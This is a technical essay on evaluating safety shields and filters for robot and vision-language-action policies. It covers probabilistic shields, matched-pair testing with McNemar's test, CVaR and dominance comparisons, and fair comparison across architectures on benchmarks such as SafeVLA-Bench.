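*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) limits the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state. In one of its examples, a robot faces two optional risks of 10% each, followed by an unavoidable one of 10%. Its total risk is 10% if it avoids both optional risks, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the shield should allow either optional risk but not both, so it has to keep track of whether the robot has already taken one.

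One solution is to keep a running total of the extra risk. The safest behaviour leaves a margin of 10 percentage points below the limit. The first option uses 9 of them and the second would use another 8.1, so the shield blocks the second option.

This fails when chance decides where the robot goes. Suppose a robot enters room A or room B with equal probability, and each room offers one safe action and one that always ends in disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both exceeds it. When the robot is in room A, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in room B, so it must either block an acceptable policy or risk allowing an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no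 shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. A shield can do both when the limit is zero, as in the logic-based shield.

This shield keeps the safety guarantee but gives the policy less freedom. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. A program then tries adding choices from a log of past runs, each together with the history that led to it. After each addition, the program computes the highest whole-run risk that any permitted policy could cause, and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. An online version collects the choices during operation and updates the shield between episodes. Updating it during an episode would break the guarantee, because the shield could then permit the disastrous action in whichever room the robot entered.

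The shields were tested on a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device and two drone delivery tasks. The table gives some results for agents trained only for reward. Each cell for a shield shows the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of actions the shield allowed. The per-step shield blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by too much. The whole-run shield is the version built from logs.

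| Task | Limit | No shield | Logic-based | Per-step | Whole-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Battery device | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone | 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20%, 66% |
| Larger drone task | 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20%, 74% |

On the battery device and the smaller drone task, the per-step shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. This shield was over the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit in the main comparison. In the last row, it was both safer and more permissive than the whole-run shield, but its design didn't guarantee this. The whole-run shield can be very restrictive. When the corridor's limit was 5%, it allowed only 2% of actions, the same as the logic-based shield.

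Memory accounts for part of the gain. On the smaller drone task with a limit of 20%, the shield allowed 66% of actions when it used the robot's history and 24% when it ignored that history. Even the slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, so speed was not an obstacle. The larger obstacle is that the guarantee assumes all transition probabilities are known, and the biggest task had about 87,000 states. A camera-guided arm in a kitchen has no known model, and its possible states are too numerous to list.

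A whole-run limit also controls how often bad episodes happen, but not how bad they are. If a bad episode has a cost of 1,000 and every other episode has a cost of 0, a limit of 5% permits a CVaR at 0.1 of 500. For the controller to be tail-safe with a budget of 25, the limit would have to be 0.25%.

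## Comparing the same policy with and without a shield

To measure a shield's effect on a policy, an evaluator can run every test episode twice, once with the shield off and once with it on. Both runs use the same policy weights, scene, initial state and random seed, so they form a matched pair and are identical until the shield first changes an action.

### Why pairing helps and why pairs drift apart

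Some scenes are harder than others, and if two controllers run on separate sets of scenes, one of them may get the easier set. Pairing removes this luck. If $X$ is the score of the unshielded run and $Y$ the score of the shielded run, the average difference over $n$ pairs has the variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{n}.$$

The covariance between the two controllers' results is zero when they run on unrelated scenes. When they run on the same scenes, and the scenes that are hard for one are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the same number of episodes gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

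The two runs match exactly until the shield first intervenes. After that, the robot is in a different position, the policy receives different observations, and people nearby may react differently. The random numbers can also differ. For example, if a simulator draws sensor noise and obstacle movements from one random number generator, and the shield samples alternative actions from the same generator, one intervention changes every later draw. Giving each source of randomness its own generator, indexed by time step, prevents this but not the physical divergence. The longer an episode continues after the first intervention, the less the two runs usually have in common and the less pairing helps. The comparison remains fair because each run is still an ordinary episode of its own controller.

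If the shield never intervened, the two paired episodes should be identical at every step. If they differ, some randomness is uncontrolled, and the evaluator should find its source before drawing conclusions from individual pairs.

Some tests hold more conditions constant between the two runs than others. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested filters for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. In the simulation, the car ahead follows a fixed speed profile and does not react, so both runs of a pair face the same traffic throughout.

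### Failures that the shield prevents and failures it adds

Suppose a test of 1,000 matched pairs gives these counts:

| | Safe with shield | Fails with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without shield | 950 | 8 |
| Fails without shield | 30 | 12 |

The failure rate is 4.2% without the shield (42 episodes) and 2.0% with it (20 episodes). The 962 pairs with the same result in both runs do not favour either controller, so McNemar's test uses only the other 38. If the shield made no difference to the failure rate, each of those 38 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b = 30$ and $c = 8$, the exact two-sided p-value is

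$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}} \approx 0.0005 .$$

A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. The reduction is 2.2 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.4. Unpaired tests with the same failure rates would need about 1,600 episodes per controller to reach the same precision.

Eight episodes failed only with the shield, which the two failure rates alone don't show. A different shield that prevented 22 failures and added none would also lower the rate from 4.2% to 2.0%. The shield in the table prevents more than 22 failures, but it also puts people at risk in scenes that the policy handles safely without it. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of added failures is 0.3% to 1.6%.

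An added failure may be due to chance rather than a defect in the shield. For example, the shield may have delayed the robot by two seconds, so that it met a pedestrian it would otherwise have missed. The evaluator can check for a systematic fault by rerunning each of the eight scenes twenty times per controller with new random noise. If the shielded controller fails 18 times in a scene and the unshielded one fails once, the shield has a systematic problem with that scene. If both rarely fail, the original failure was probably chance.

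Zhou and colleagues report this kind of pair count for their cruise-control filters. They tested twelve policies with fixed weights under every combination of four sets of car and road conditions, two driving patterns for the car ahead, and 25 random starts. This gave 2,400 pairs of runs, each run lasting up to 50 seconds. A run was safe if the car never collided and always kept a gap of at least 3 m plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds, which is 25.5 m in total at 15 m/s.

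Without a filter, 1,001 runs were safe and 904 ended in a collision. With the adaptive filter, which adjusts its safety margin to recent prediction errors, 2,262 were safe and none ended in a collision. The filter made 1,261 unsafe runs safe and no safe run unsafe. Another 138 runs were unsafe both with and without it.

The design of the filter and the simulation helps explain why the filter added no failures. The filter's corrections are always towards harder braking, which makes its constraints easier to meet and tends to widen the gap on which the score depends. The simulation also has no car behind, so sudden braking cannot cause a rear-end collision.

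The 2,400 pairs are also not independent, because all twelve policies share the same 200 starts. Applying the zero-failure rule to the 1,001 runs that were safe without the filter would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of added failures. Counting the 200 starts instead raises the limit to about 1.5%.

McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, which these are not, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as supplementary. In one comparison, they added a fixed safety margin to an otherwise identical filter, which made 110 runs safe and one unsafe. The exact test gives $p = 2(1+111)/2^{111}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-32}$, but this value shouldn't be taken literally because the pairs are dependent. They rely instead on a bootstrap that resamples whole starts, each with the results of all twelve policies. It estimates that the margin increased the share of safe runs by 4.5 percentage points,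 with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 5.5.

With fewer starts, a simpler method is to average the differences within each start and treat each average as one observation. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) did this for simulated drone teams in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, though they did not compare policies with and without a shield. They ran 240 episodes per team from 30 random seeds. The share of episodes in which an intruder's attack succeeded was 17 percentage points higher for one team than for another, with an interval of 9 to 24 points calculated from the 30 seed averages.

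Published rates without pair counts don't determine how many failures a shield adds. *VLSA* reports a test of AEGIS, its shield for VLAs, on 32 tabletop scenarios with 50 episodes each. When the robot could both move and rotate its gripper, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without the shield and 68.9% with it. AEGIS clearly prevents many collisions, but the paper has no pair table, so the shield could also have added collisions in anywhere from none to about 270 of the 1,600 episodes. The upper limit is the number of episodes that were collision-free without the shield.

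### Comparing graded scores

A failure count gives every failure the same weight. Suppose each run in the 1,000 invented pairs also has an episodic cost, which is 0 for safe runs. The 30 failures that the shield prevents have a cost of 100 each without it. The 12 shared failures have a cost of 200 each in both runs, and the 8 failures that the shield adds have a cost of 300 each because the robot stops inside a hazard.

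Plotting both exceedance curves on the same axes shows where the shield helps. A logarithmic vertical axis keeps rates of 1% and 0.1% readable. At thresholds below 100, the shield lowers the exceedance rate from 4.2% to 2.0%. Between 100 and 200 it raises the rate from 1.2% to 2.0%, and between 200 and 300 from zero to 0.8%. Differences of quantiles and of CVaR show the same reversal:

| Measure | Shield off | Shield on | Difference |
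|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 5.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.97 quantile | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0.99 quantile | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.995 quantile | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 54 | 48 | −6 |
| CVaR at 0.01 | 200 | 280 | +80 |

These differences compare two distributions, so the 0.97 quantile can fall by 100 even if no single scene's cost falls by 100. Measuring changes within scenes requires pairing each scene's cost with the shield and its cost without it. Here, cost falls by 100 in 30 scenes, rises by 300 in eight and stays the same in the rest. A scatter plot with one point per pair shows such changes, even in the extreme case where a shield moves the harm to different scenes but leaves the distribution unchanged.

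The evaluator can put an interval on a difference in CVaR by bootstrapping whole pairs, keeping each pair's two costs together, and computing the difference for every resample. In the example, the standard error is about 10, compared with about 14 if the two controllers were resampled separately. The interval for the change in CVaR at 0.1 is roughly −26 to 14. Because it includes zero, the test that clearly established a lower failure rate cannot establish whether CVaR at 0.1 went up or down. The interval also has the bootstrap's usual weakness in the tail.

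#### Dominance and crossing curves

One controller can be better at every threshold. The shielded cost $C_S$ has first-order stochastic dominance over the unshielded cost $C_U$ if

$$P(C_S > x) \le P(C_U > x) \quad \text{for all } x .$$

The shielded curve then never lies above the unshielded one. Expected harm is no higher with the shield for any harm function that does not decrease with cost, so the comparison does not depend on the choice of budget or CVaR level.

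Second-order dominance is a weaker condition. For costs, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(C_S - t, 0)] \le \mathbb{E}[\max(C_U - t, 0)] \quad \text{for all } t,$$

which is equivalent to a CVaR that is no higher at any level. The curves may cross as long as the shielded controller has the lighter tail. Suppose a barrier filter turns ten episodes with a cost of 100 into twenty with a cost of 30, and the other episodes cost nothing. More episodes have some cost, so first-order dominance fails, but CVaR is lower at every level. The shielded controller is then at least as good for every harm function that increases with cost and grows at a steady or accelerating rate.

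In the 1,000-pair example, neither controller dominates in either sense. The shield raises CVaR when the average covers less than the worst 3.6% of episodes and lowers it when the average covers more. If harm is proportional to cost, the shield reduces harm by 11%, but if harm grows with the square of the cost, the shield raises it from 780 to 1,200 per episode. Because the CVaR curves cross, the choice between controllers depends on how much worse a cost of 300 is than a cost of 100, and a statistical test cannot determine that.

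A sample can provide evidence against dominance but cannot fully establish it, because dominance must hold at every threshold, including those above the highest cost in the test.

#### Why the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test misses the tail

The usual test for a difference between two distributions is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two distribution functions. With 1,000 independent episodes per controller, the gap must be about 6.1 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap in the example is 2.2 points, which is not significant. A gap of that size would need about 7,600 episodes per controller to be significant.

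The test ignores the pairing and, like the DKW inequality, applies the same margin everywhere without using the greater precision available in the tail. If both controllers exceed some cost in fewer than 6% of episodes, the test cannot detect any difference between them beyond that cost, however severe the failures are.

McNemar's test at a few thresholds chosen in advance works better. At a threshold of 25, it gives the p-value of 0.0005 reported earlier. At a threshold of 250, eight pairs exceed the threshold only with the shield and none only without it, so $p = 2/2^8 \approx 0.008$. Both results remain significant after dividing the 5% error rate by two to account for the two tests, so the crossing is hard to dismiss as noise.

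#### A CVaR over datasets

The meaning of a CVaR also depends on what kind of cases it averages. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) computed policies from a fixed set of recorded data, with and without a shield built from the same data. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, each time recording a new dataset, computing a policy with each method and calculating each policy's expected return. Their CVaR at 0.01 is the average of the ten lowest of these expected returns.

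The worst cases are therefore unlucky datasets rather than bad episodes. A policy that gets a return of 1 in 99% of episodes, but falls into a hole and gets −10 in the other 1%, has an expected return of 0.89. If every dataset led to this policy, the CVaR over datasets would also be 0.89, while the worst 1% of episodes would average −10.

A CVaR over datasets is useful to someone who will collect data once and must accept the resulting policy. The shield helped most with small datasets, and its benefit was generally larger in this CVaR than in the average. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every dataset size. Because the rewards in these tasks include penalties for reaching unsafe states, the result suggests that the shielded policies are safer, but it doesn't show how cost varies between episodes of one policy.

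### Policies that depend on their shield

The comparison so far assumes that the policy trained without the shield. A policy that trains with one may never experience the consequences of its unsafe actions. If it steers towards a wall, the shield corrects it, and the policy then collects the reward for reaching the goal. If the training algorithm credits that reward to the proposed action, the policy learns that steering towards the wall earns reward.

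Testing this takes four arms, from two ways of training and two ways of deploying. The failure rates below are invented:

| | Deployed without shield | Deployed with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without shield | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Trained with shield | 15.0% | 1.0% |

The policy trained with the shield is safer than the other policy when both run with the shield (right-hand column), but much more dangerous when both run without it (left-hand column). An evaluator who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that training with the shield is better. Removing the shield raises the failure rate by 14 percentage points for the policy trained with it and by 2.2 points for the other. The 11.8-point difference measures how much more the shield-trained policy depends on the shield.

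Such dependence can still be acceptable if the shield rarely fails. Suppose the shield is unavailable in a share $u$ of episodes. The policy trained with it then fails in $1 + 14u$ percent of episodes and the other in $2 + 2.2u$ percent, so the dependent policy fails less often if the shield is missing in less than about 8.5% of episodes. This assumes that outages are unrelated to how hard the scene is. A dark room may impair both the policy and the shield's camera, and then even rare outages could be harmful.

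The two cells in each row use the same weights and can form matched pairs. Because the rows contain different policies, a conclusion about the effect of training with a shield requires several training seeds per row, even if all four arms use the same scenes.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested a shield on simulated robots with varying gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. The shield estimates the current dynamics from recent movements and picks among actions it predicts to be safe. The study also tested a change to the training objective that discourages unsafe actions, both alone and combined with the shield. Each variant was trained separately for 2 million steps, apparently with the shield already active in the shielded variants, so comparing them with the unshielded variants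 changes both the training and the use of the shield during testing.

The settings ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The harder test used settings between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, with more obstacles. Each variant had three training seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed. Combining the shield with the new objective gave the best balance of return and safety, and largely kept that balance in the harder test. But the shield could have improved the result by correcting actions, by changing what the policy learned, or both. Rerunning the trained policies with the shield switched off would separate these effects.

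None of the four shielding studies fills all four cells, and none publishes the distribution of cost over episodes:

| Study | Comparison | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Same weights, filter on or off | Counts of safe runs and changed pairs, averages |
| *VLSA* | Same weights, shield on or off | Rates and average episode lengths |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Separate policies computed from the same data | Average and CVaR over datasets |
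| Kwon and colleagues | Separately trained variants | Average return and cost rate per policy |

Galesloot and colleagues' work fits the four-arm design only loosely, because they apply the shield while computing the policy. The finished policy contains only actions that the shield allows, so there is no separate shield to switch off.

### What to record about interventions

A log of the shield's interventions helps explain why the two runs of a pair ended differently. For each intervention, it should include the time step, the proposed and executed actions, the rule that triggered the intervention, and the predicted safety margin. For the eight added failures in the example, the log would show whether the shield intervened just before the failure or long before it.

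The word "intervention" also needs a definition. Kwon and colleagues report that their shield triggered in 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task. A trigger means only that the robot was close enough to a hazard for a full check. The shield then samples several actions from the policy and picks at random among those with the highest safety scores, so it can change the robot's movement even when the policy's own choice would have been safe. The trigger rate therefore doesn't measure how often the policy was about to do something dangerous.

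Logs should also separate corrections from emergency actions. In a smaller test of 180 runs, Zhou and colleagues examined the 1,241 steps, out of 90,000, at which the adaptive filter found no correction and applied maximum braking. On 808 of these steps no available action satisfied the constraints, and on the other 433 the optimisation program failed. The car was closer than the safety rule allows on 276 of the 808 steps and on none of the 433. A better optimiser would therefore remove about a third of the emergency braking, but probably few of the violations that occurred during emergency braking.

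An evaluator can also run the shield during the unshielded episodes without letting it act, and record when it would have intervened. If it would have intervened in 200 of 1,000 episodes and only 42 of the 1,000 failed, at least 158 of the 200 were safe without it. Intervening in some of those episodes may still have been sensible, because an episode can end safely after taking a risk that was worth avoiding. If the simulator can save its state, only the 200 episodes need to be rerun with the shield active, each from the point where it would first have intervened.

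### Other reasons for a better safety score

The task outcome of each pair matters too, because a shield that stops the robot at the first step would prevent all 42 failures in the example and add none. If the robot completes the task in 12 of the 30 episodes that the shield made safe and stands still in the other 18, the shield has avoided harm in all 30 but allowed the robot to do the job safely in only 12.

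Galesloot and colleagues observed this on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. With small datasets, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. The unshielded policies also failed to reach the goal and took unsafe actions, so the shield still improved safety.

The AEGIS shield raised the overall success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Without the shield, the robot often knocked over obstacles, which then hid or blocked the object it was supposed to pick up. On the longest tasks, the shield raised the share of collision-free episodes from 16.5% to 59.8%, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* attributes such failures to unfamiliar situations. The shield may avoid an obstacle by lifting the gripper higher than it was in most of the training data, and the policy may then behave erratically. When the robot could move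 its gripper but not rotate it, the shield raised success on these long tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%.

Interventions can also lengthen an episode, which gives the robot more time to accumulate cost. On the long tasks with rotation, the average episode grew from 420.5 to 455.1 steps. Dividing cost by episode length can hide the increase. If a robot spends on average 3 of 300 steps in violation without a shield and 3.6 of 450 steps with one, its rate per step falls from 1% to 0.8% while its total rises by 20%.

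The opposite problem occurs when unshielded episodes end early. In the cruise-control test, a typical measure of jerky driving rose from 0.88 m/s³ without a filter to 3.24 with the adaptive one. The two figures cover different stretches of driving because 904 of the unfiltered runs stopped at a collision, although the filter very likely makes the ride rougher. The time limit can also change which filter looks best. In a set of 120 pairs, 100% of runs with the adaptive filter were safe after 10 seconds and 87.5% after 50. A simpler filter that guards against eight possible combinations of car weight, slope and engine response kept 98.3% of runs safe at both times.

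A shield can have an advantage when it uses the same rule as the score. The cruise-control filter enforces the same minimum gap that decides whether a run counts as safe. Kwon and colleagues use one safety function both to assign costs and to rank actions. Sharing a rule is reasonable if the rule describes the actual harm, but it makes the test easier than one with an independent score, and errors in the rule go unnoticed. The cruise-control filter also eliminated collisions, which is a partial check because collisions do not depend on the exact minimum gap. AEGIS had a harder test because it had to locate obstacles from camera images, while the benchmark counted actual collisions.

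The cruise-control filters also read the speeds and the gap from the simulator without sensor error. All four tested combinations of car and road conditions are among the eight that the simpler filter guards against. That filter kept 2,375 of the 2,400 runs safe, more than any other. A stricter test would give both filters noisy sensor readings and include cars heavier or lighter than any they were designed for.

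## Fair comparison between controllers of different architectures

Switching a shield on or off changes one component of a controller, but two controllers of different architectures may also differ in their cameras, training data, speed and tuning. Any of these differences can make one controller safer than the other. The claim being tested determines which factors an evaluator should hold equal.

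### Architectures and complete systems

A company choosing between two robots needs to know which complete system is safer, including its sensors and any shield, but a researcher testing whether one type of network produces safer policies than another needs to keep the rest of the system the same.

| Comparison | Held equal | Allowed to differ | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete systems | Tasks, initial states, safety rules | Everything the supplier chose | This system is safer than that one on these tasks |
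| Architectures | Also training data, sensors, tuning effort, checkpoint rule | The network and the settings it needs, with several training seeds each | This architecture tends to produce safer policies when trained this way |
| One component | Everything else | That component | The component changes safety in this system |

Fan and colleagues compared 24 VLAs as complete systems, running each as its developers had released it and changing only the adapter that supplies the camera images. Eighteen ran on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nine ran in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365. Three of these models ran on both, making 27 entries. The results can help readers choose between these models, but they cannot show that architecture caused a difference, because the developers also trained their models differently.

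Training can change a model's safety considerably even when its architecture stays the same. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues took one of the models, $\pi_{0.5}$, and collected 607 pairs of successful episodes. The two episodes in each pair started from the same initial state, but one was safe and the other unsafe. After they trained the model to prefer the safe episodes, the share of its episodes that were safe rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training seeds.

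The choice of checkpoint, the network's saved state at some point in training, can matter even more. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a real two-armed robot fold a towel using two checkpoints from the same training run. The policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials after 10,000 training steps and in 92% after 80,000. An evaluator who compared an early checkpoint of one architecture with a late checkpoint of another could easily mistake the effect of additional training for an effect of architecture.

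### Conditions to equalise

Both controllers should face the same tasks and initial states, ideally as matched pairs. Fan and colleagues report that $\pi_{0.5}$ was safe in 75.5% of 200 episodes on one group of LIBERO tasks in their main comparison. In a separate measurement on the same tasks, before the extra training described above, it was safe in 85.0% of 200 episodes. If the model was the same both times, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large between independent samples, so one set of initial states was probably harder.

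The same seed does not guarantee the same scene. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found that the driving simulator MetaDrive can randomise traffic at every reset, regardless of the scenario seed. They fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode. In Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator, they could not seed the resets, so they ran 200 unpaired episodes per policy.

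The mix of tasks also affects the size of the measured difference between controllers. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, ACT completed tasks safely 57% as often as OpenVLA-oft when the hazard was doing steps in the wrong order, but only 34% as often when the hazard was a hot object. A benchmark with more hot objects would show a larger gap between the same two policies.

The controllers should also be scored under the same safety rules, with unsafe time measured in the same way. If each unsafe control step adds 1 to the episode's cost, one second in a hazard adds 10 for a controller that runs at ten steps per second and 50 for one that runs at fifty. Measuring unsafe time in seconds removes this difference if the simulator checks both controllers for violations equally often.

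Sensors are harder to equalise. A policy that reads exact obstacle positions from the simulator has an advantage over one that must find them in camera images. Both should receive the same observations if the comparison is meant to support a claim about architectures. If it is between complete systems, each can keep its own sensors, but neither should receive information that it would lack on a real robot. Extra information during training is a separate matter. In the study by Tetteh and Fleming, a vision-language model scored rendered images during training, but the policy never received them.

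#### Speed and randomness

Many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, so the results don't show the effect of the delay from a slow network. If a person's hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the policy takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the hand has moved 10 cm by the time the robot acts. A fair test of complete systems should keep the simulated world moving for as long as the computation takes on the hardware that the robot will use.

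Many policies use action chunking, meaning they output a sequence of actions at once. A policy that executes 40 actions at 20 steps per second acts for two seconds without using a new image. Forcing it to replan at every step would make it more responsive, but might make its motion worse or exceed the available computing time. It is better to run each controller at the chunk length intended for deployment, and to vary that length in a separate test if the claim concerns architecture.

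An evaluator should also let each controller choose actions as it will in deployment, whether by sampling or by taking the mean, and repeat each initial state several times if the controller samples. Tetteh and Fleming execute the mean action, which is easy to compute because their policies output a normal distribution. But a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action, may have learned to pass an obstacle on either side, and its average action could then lead straight into the obstacle.

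#### Tuning and the choice of baseline

Tuning effort cannot be exactly equal across architectures. Ten trial runs may be plenty for a method with one sensitive setting but too few for a method with five. A reasonable compromise is to give each architecture the same computing budget, write down in advance the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and test the chosen policies on new episodes.

An experiment by Tetteh and Fleming shows how much the baseline can matter. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, to add a bonus to the reward of PPO-Lagrangian. On FormulaOne-L2, a simulated race track, they counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget.

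| Controller | Training runs | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP | 5 | 8 of 100 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched settings | 2 | 1 of 40 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, other settings | 3 | 11 of 60 |

The car appears less safe with CLIP than with the matched baseline, but safer than with the unmatched one. The unmatched baseline differed in its number of policy updates, initial Lagrange multiplier and training seeds. With only two or three runs per baseline, luck in training may also explain part of the gap. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the comparison is uninformative about safety.

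### Low cost without task progress

The FormulaOne-L2 track has seven stages, 200 barriers and a limit of 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming ran 50 episodes for each of 20 trained policies, and no policy completed a stage in any of the 1,000 episodes. A low cost on this track is therefore no evidence that a policy can drive the route safely.

The cost also rose with the distance driven. Across the averages of six groups of policies, cost had a correlation of 0.978 with path length and 0.991 with net progress. But there are only six points, and two groups account for much of the correlation. The other four groups drove similar distances, between 1.91 and 2.31 units, yet their mean costs varied by a factor of 2.5. If cost were proportional to distance, distance would explain only a factor of about 1.2, leaving at least a twofold difference in cost per unit of distance. Some policies may have been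 more careful than others, but the data are too limited to tell this apart from luck in training.

Inactivity may also explain part of a more promising result. In the hardest MetaDrive setting, adding CLIP reduced catastrophes from 31.6% to 19.4% of 500 episodes, with ten training runs per method. But 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. The car presumably did very little in many of these episodes. Excluding all of them raises the catastrophe rates to 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, which halves the gap. This check is rough because it removes low-return episodes only if they had no cost.

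Evaluations of VLAs have found the opposite pattern. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, ACT was less successful and less safe than OpenVLA-oft, with RDT and Diffusion Policy in between on both counts. Fan and colleagues checked for inactivity by looking for episodes in which the robot never touched anything. Excluding these episodes changed the share of safe episodes by at most 3.8 percentage points for any model and group of tasks. Inactivity can explain a low cost, but evaluators have to check whether it does.

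### Ways to adjust for performance and exposure

#### Held return

A held-return comparison includes only policies with similar task performance. On LIBERO, for example, X-VLA, GR00T-N1.6 and RIPT-VLA all succeeded in about 97% of 800 episodes, and 78.2% to 81.0% of their episodes were safe. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference between two models' safe-episode rates would be about 2 points, so the 2.8-point range is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

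The return must measure the same quantity for both policies. Tetteh and Fleming logged training returns of 21.6 and 63.9 for two versions of CPO with similar costs. Once they removed the CLIP bonus, the returns differed by less than 0.1. Matching on the logged returns would have failed to pair these two policies, even though they performed almost equally well.

Comparing controllers at equal return also requires their returns to overlap. On the navigation tasks described earlier, stronger constraints pushed returns towards zero, so few constrained policies were comparable with the unconstrained ones. Even where returns overlap, a match may be partly luck, since policies of different quality can get similar test results by chance. The evaluator should choose the matching range in advance and test the matched policies again on new episodes. Policies with equal success rates may also have completed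 different tasks, with one completing the dangerous tasks and the other the easy ones.

#### Cost per unit of exposure

If $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ and $E_i$ its exposure, for instance the distance driven, the cost per unit of exposure is

$$\frac{C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n}{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n}.$$

As with cost per step, extra exposure can lower this rate while total harm rises. A delivery robot that takes longer routes may have fewer collisions per metre but more per delivery, and the rate per delivery is what matters to a customer.

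Some units of exposure may also be more dangerous than others. On FormulaOne-L2, barriers are about ten times as common near checkpoints as elsewhere. A car that reaches a checkpoint therefore has more chances to crash per metre than one that stays near the start, so cost per metre would penalise it for making progress. Cost per barrier encounter would be fairer. Cost per completed stage would be most relevant to a user, but it is undefined here because no car completed a stage.

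Per-episode exposure rates are a poor basis for CVaR because, as with cost divided by episode length, a single contact in a very short episode can score worse than repeated crashes on a long drive. The total rate is better used to check the raw costs than to replace them.

#### Plotting return against cost

The most informative approach is to train each architecture at several constraint strengths and plot every policy's mean return against its CVaR at 0.1. If one architecture has a lower CVaR at every level of return, it is the better choice on these two measures. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much task performance the user needs. The drawback is the amount of training, since two architectures, five constraint strengths and five seeds require 50 runs.

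Released VLAs usually come at a single setting, so each gives only one point on a plot of success against safety, but the plot can still help. Five models on RoboCasa-365 had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. The most successful model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, had the highest rate of unsafe success, at 37.7% of episodes. It also had a safe success in 44.2%, compared with 23.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, the least successful. Ranking the models by unsafe successes alone would put the model that most often completes a task safely in last place.

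#### Scoring only successful episodes

One might try to avoid the problem of inactivity by scoring safety only in successful episodes, but this creates a new bias. Fan and colleagues provide a clear example from a LIBERO group in which the robot puts groceries in a basket:

| Policy | Unsafe successes | Unsafe failures | All unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 0 of 139 | 29 of 61 | 14.5% |
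| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 4 of 200 | no failures | 2.0% |

OpenVLA-7B had no violations in its successful episodes, yet it was unsafe about seven times as often overall. Over 18,000 episodes with matched seeds, 58% of failures and 22% of successes involved a violation. Scoring safety only on successes therefore leaves out the episodes where violations are more common and favours policies that fail when a task becomes difficult.

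Comparing two policies only on initial states where both succeeded makes their task outcomes equal, but it also removes the difficult states. The result therefore applies only to situations that both policies can handle.

### Frequency and severity in SafeVLA-Bench

The safety rules in SafeVLA-Bench cover eight kinds of harm: three types of excessive contact force, moving a bystander object, tilting a held object, letting it slip, overloading a joint, and the arm touching itself. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so the tilt limit does not apply when the task is to put a wine bottle in a rack.

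Fan and colleagues set the thresholds without looking at the tested policies, so they could not adjust the limits to favour a model. The 200 N contact limit comes from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The joint limit comes from the robot's hardware. An object may move up to 5 mm, to separate a touch from a push, and tilt up to 15°, as a proxy for spilling. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the force limit is a reference point rather than an estimate of when a kitchen cabinet would break.

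For each violated rule with a limit $L$ and a more severe reference value $S$, they score the worst value $x$ in the episode as

$$d = \min\left(1,\; \frac{x-L}{S-L}\right).$$

For force, $L$ is 200 N and $S$ is 400 N, so a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5 and one of 500 N scores 1. A rule the robot obeyed scores 0, and any contact of the arm with itself scores 1. The episode's score is the highest of these values, and the average of the episode scores is the Violation Severity Index (VSI).

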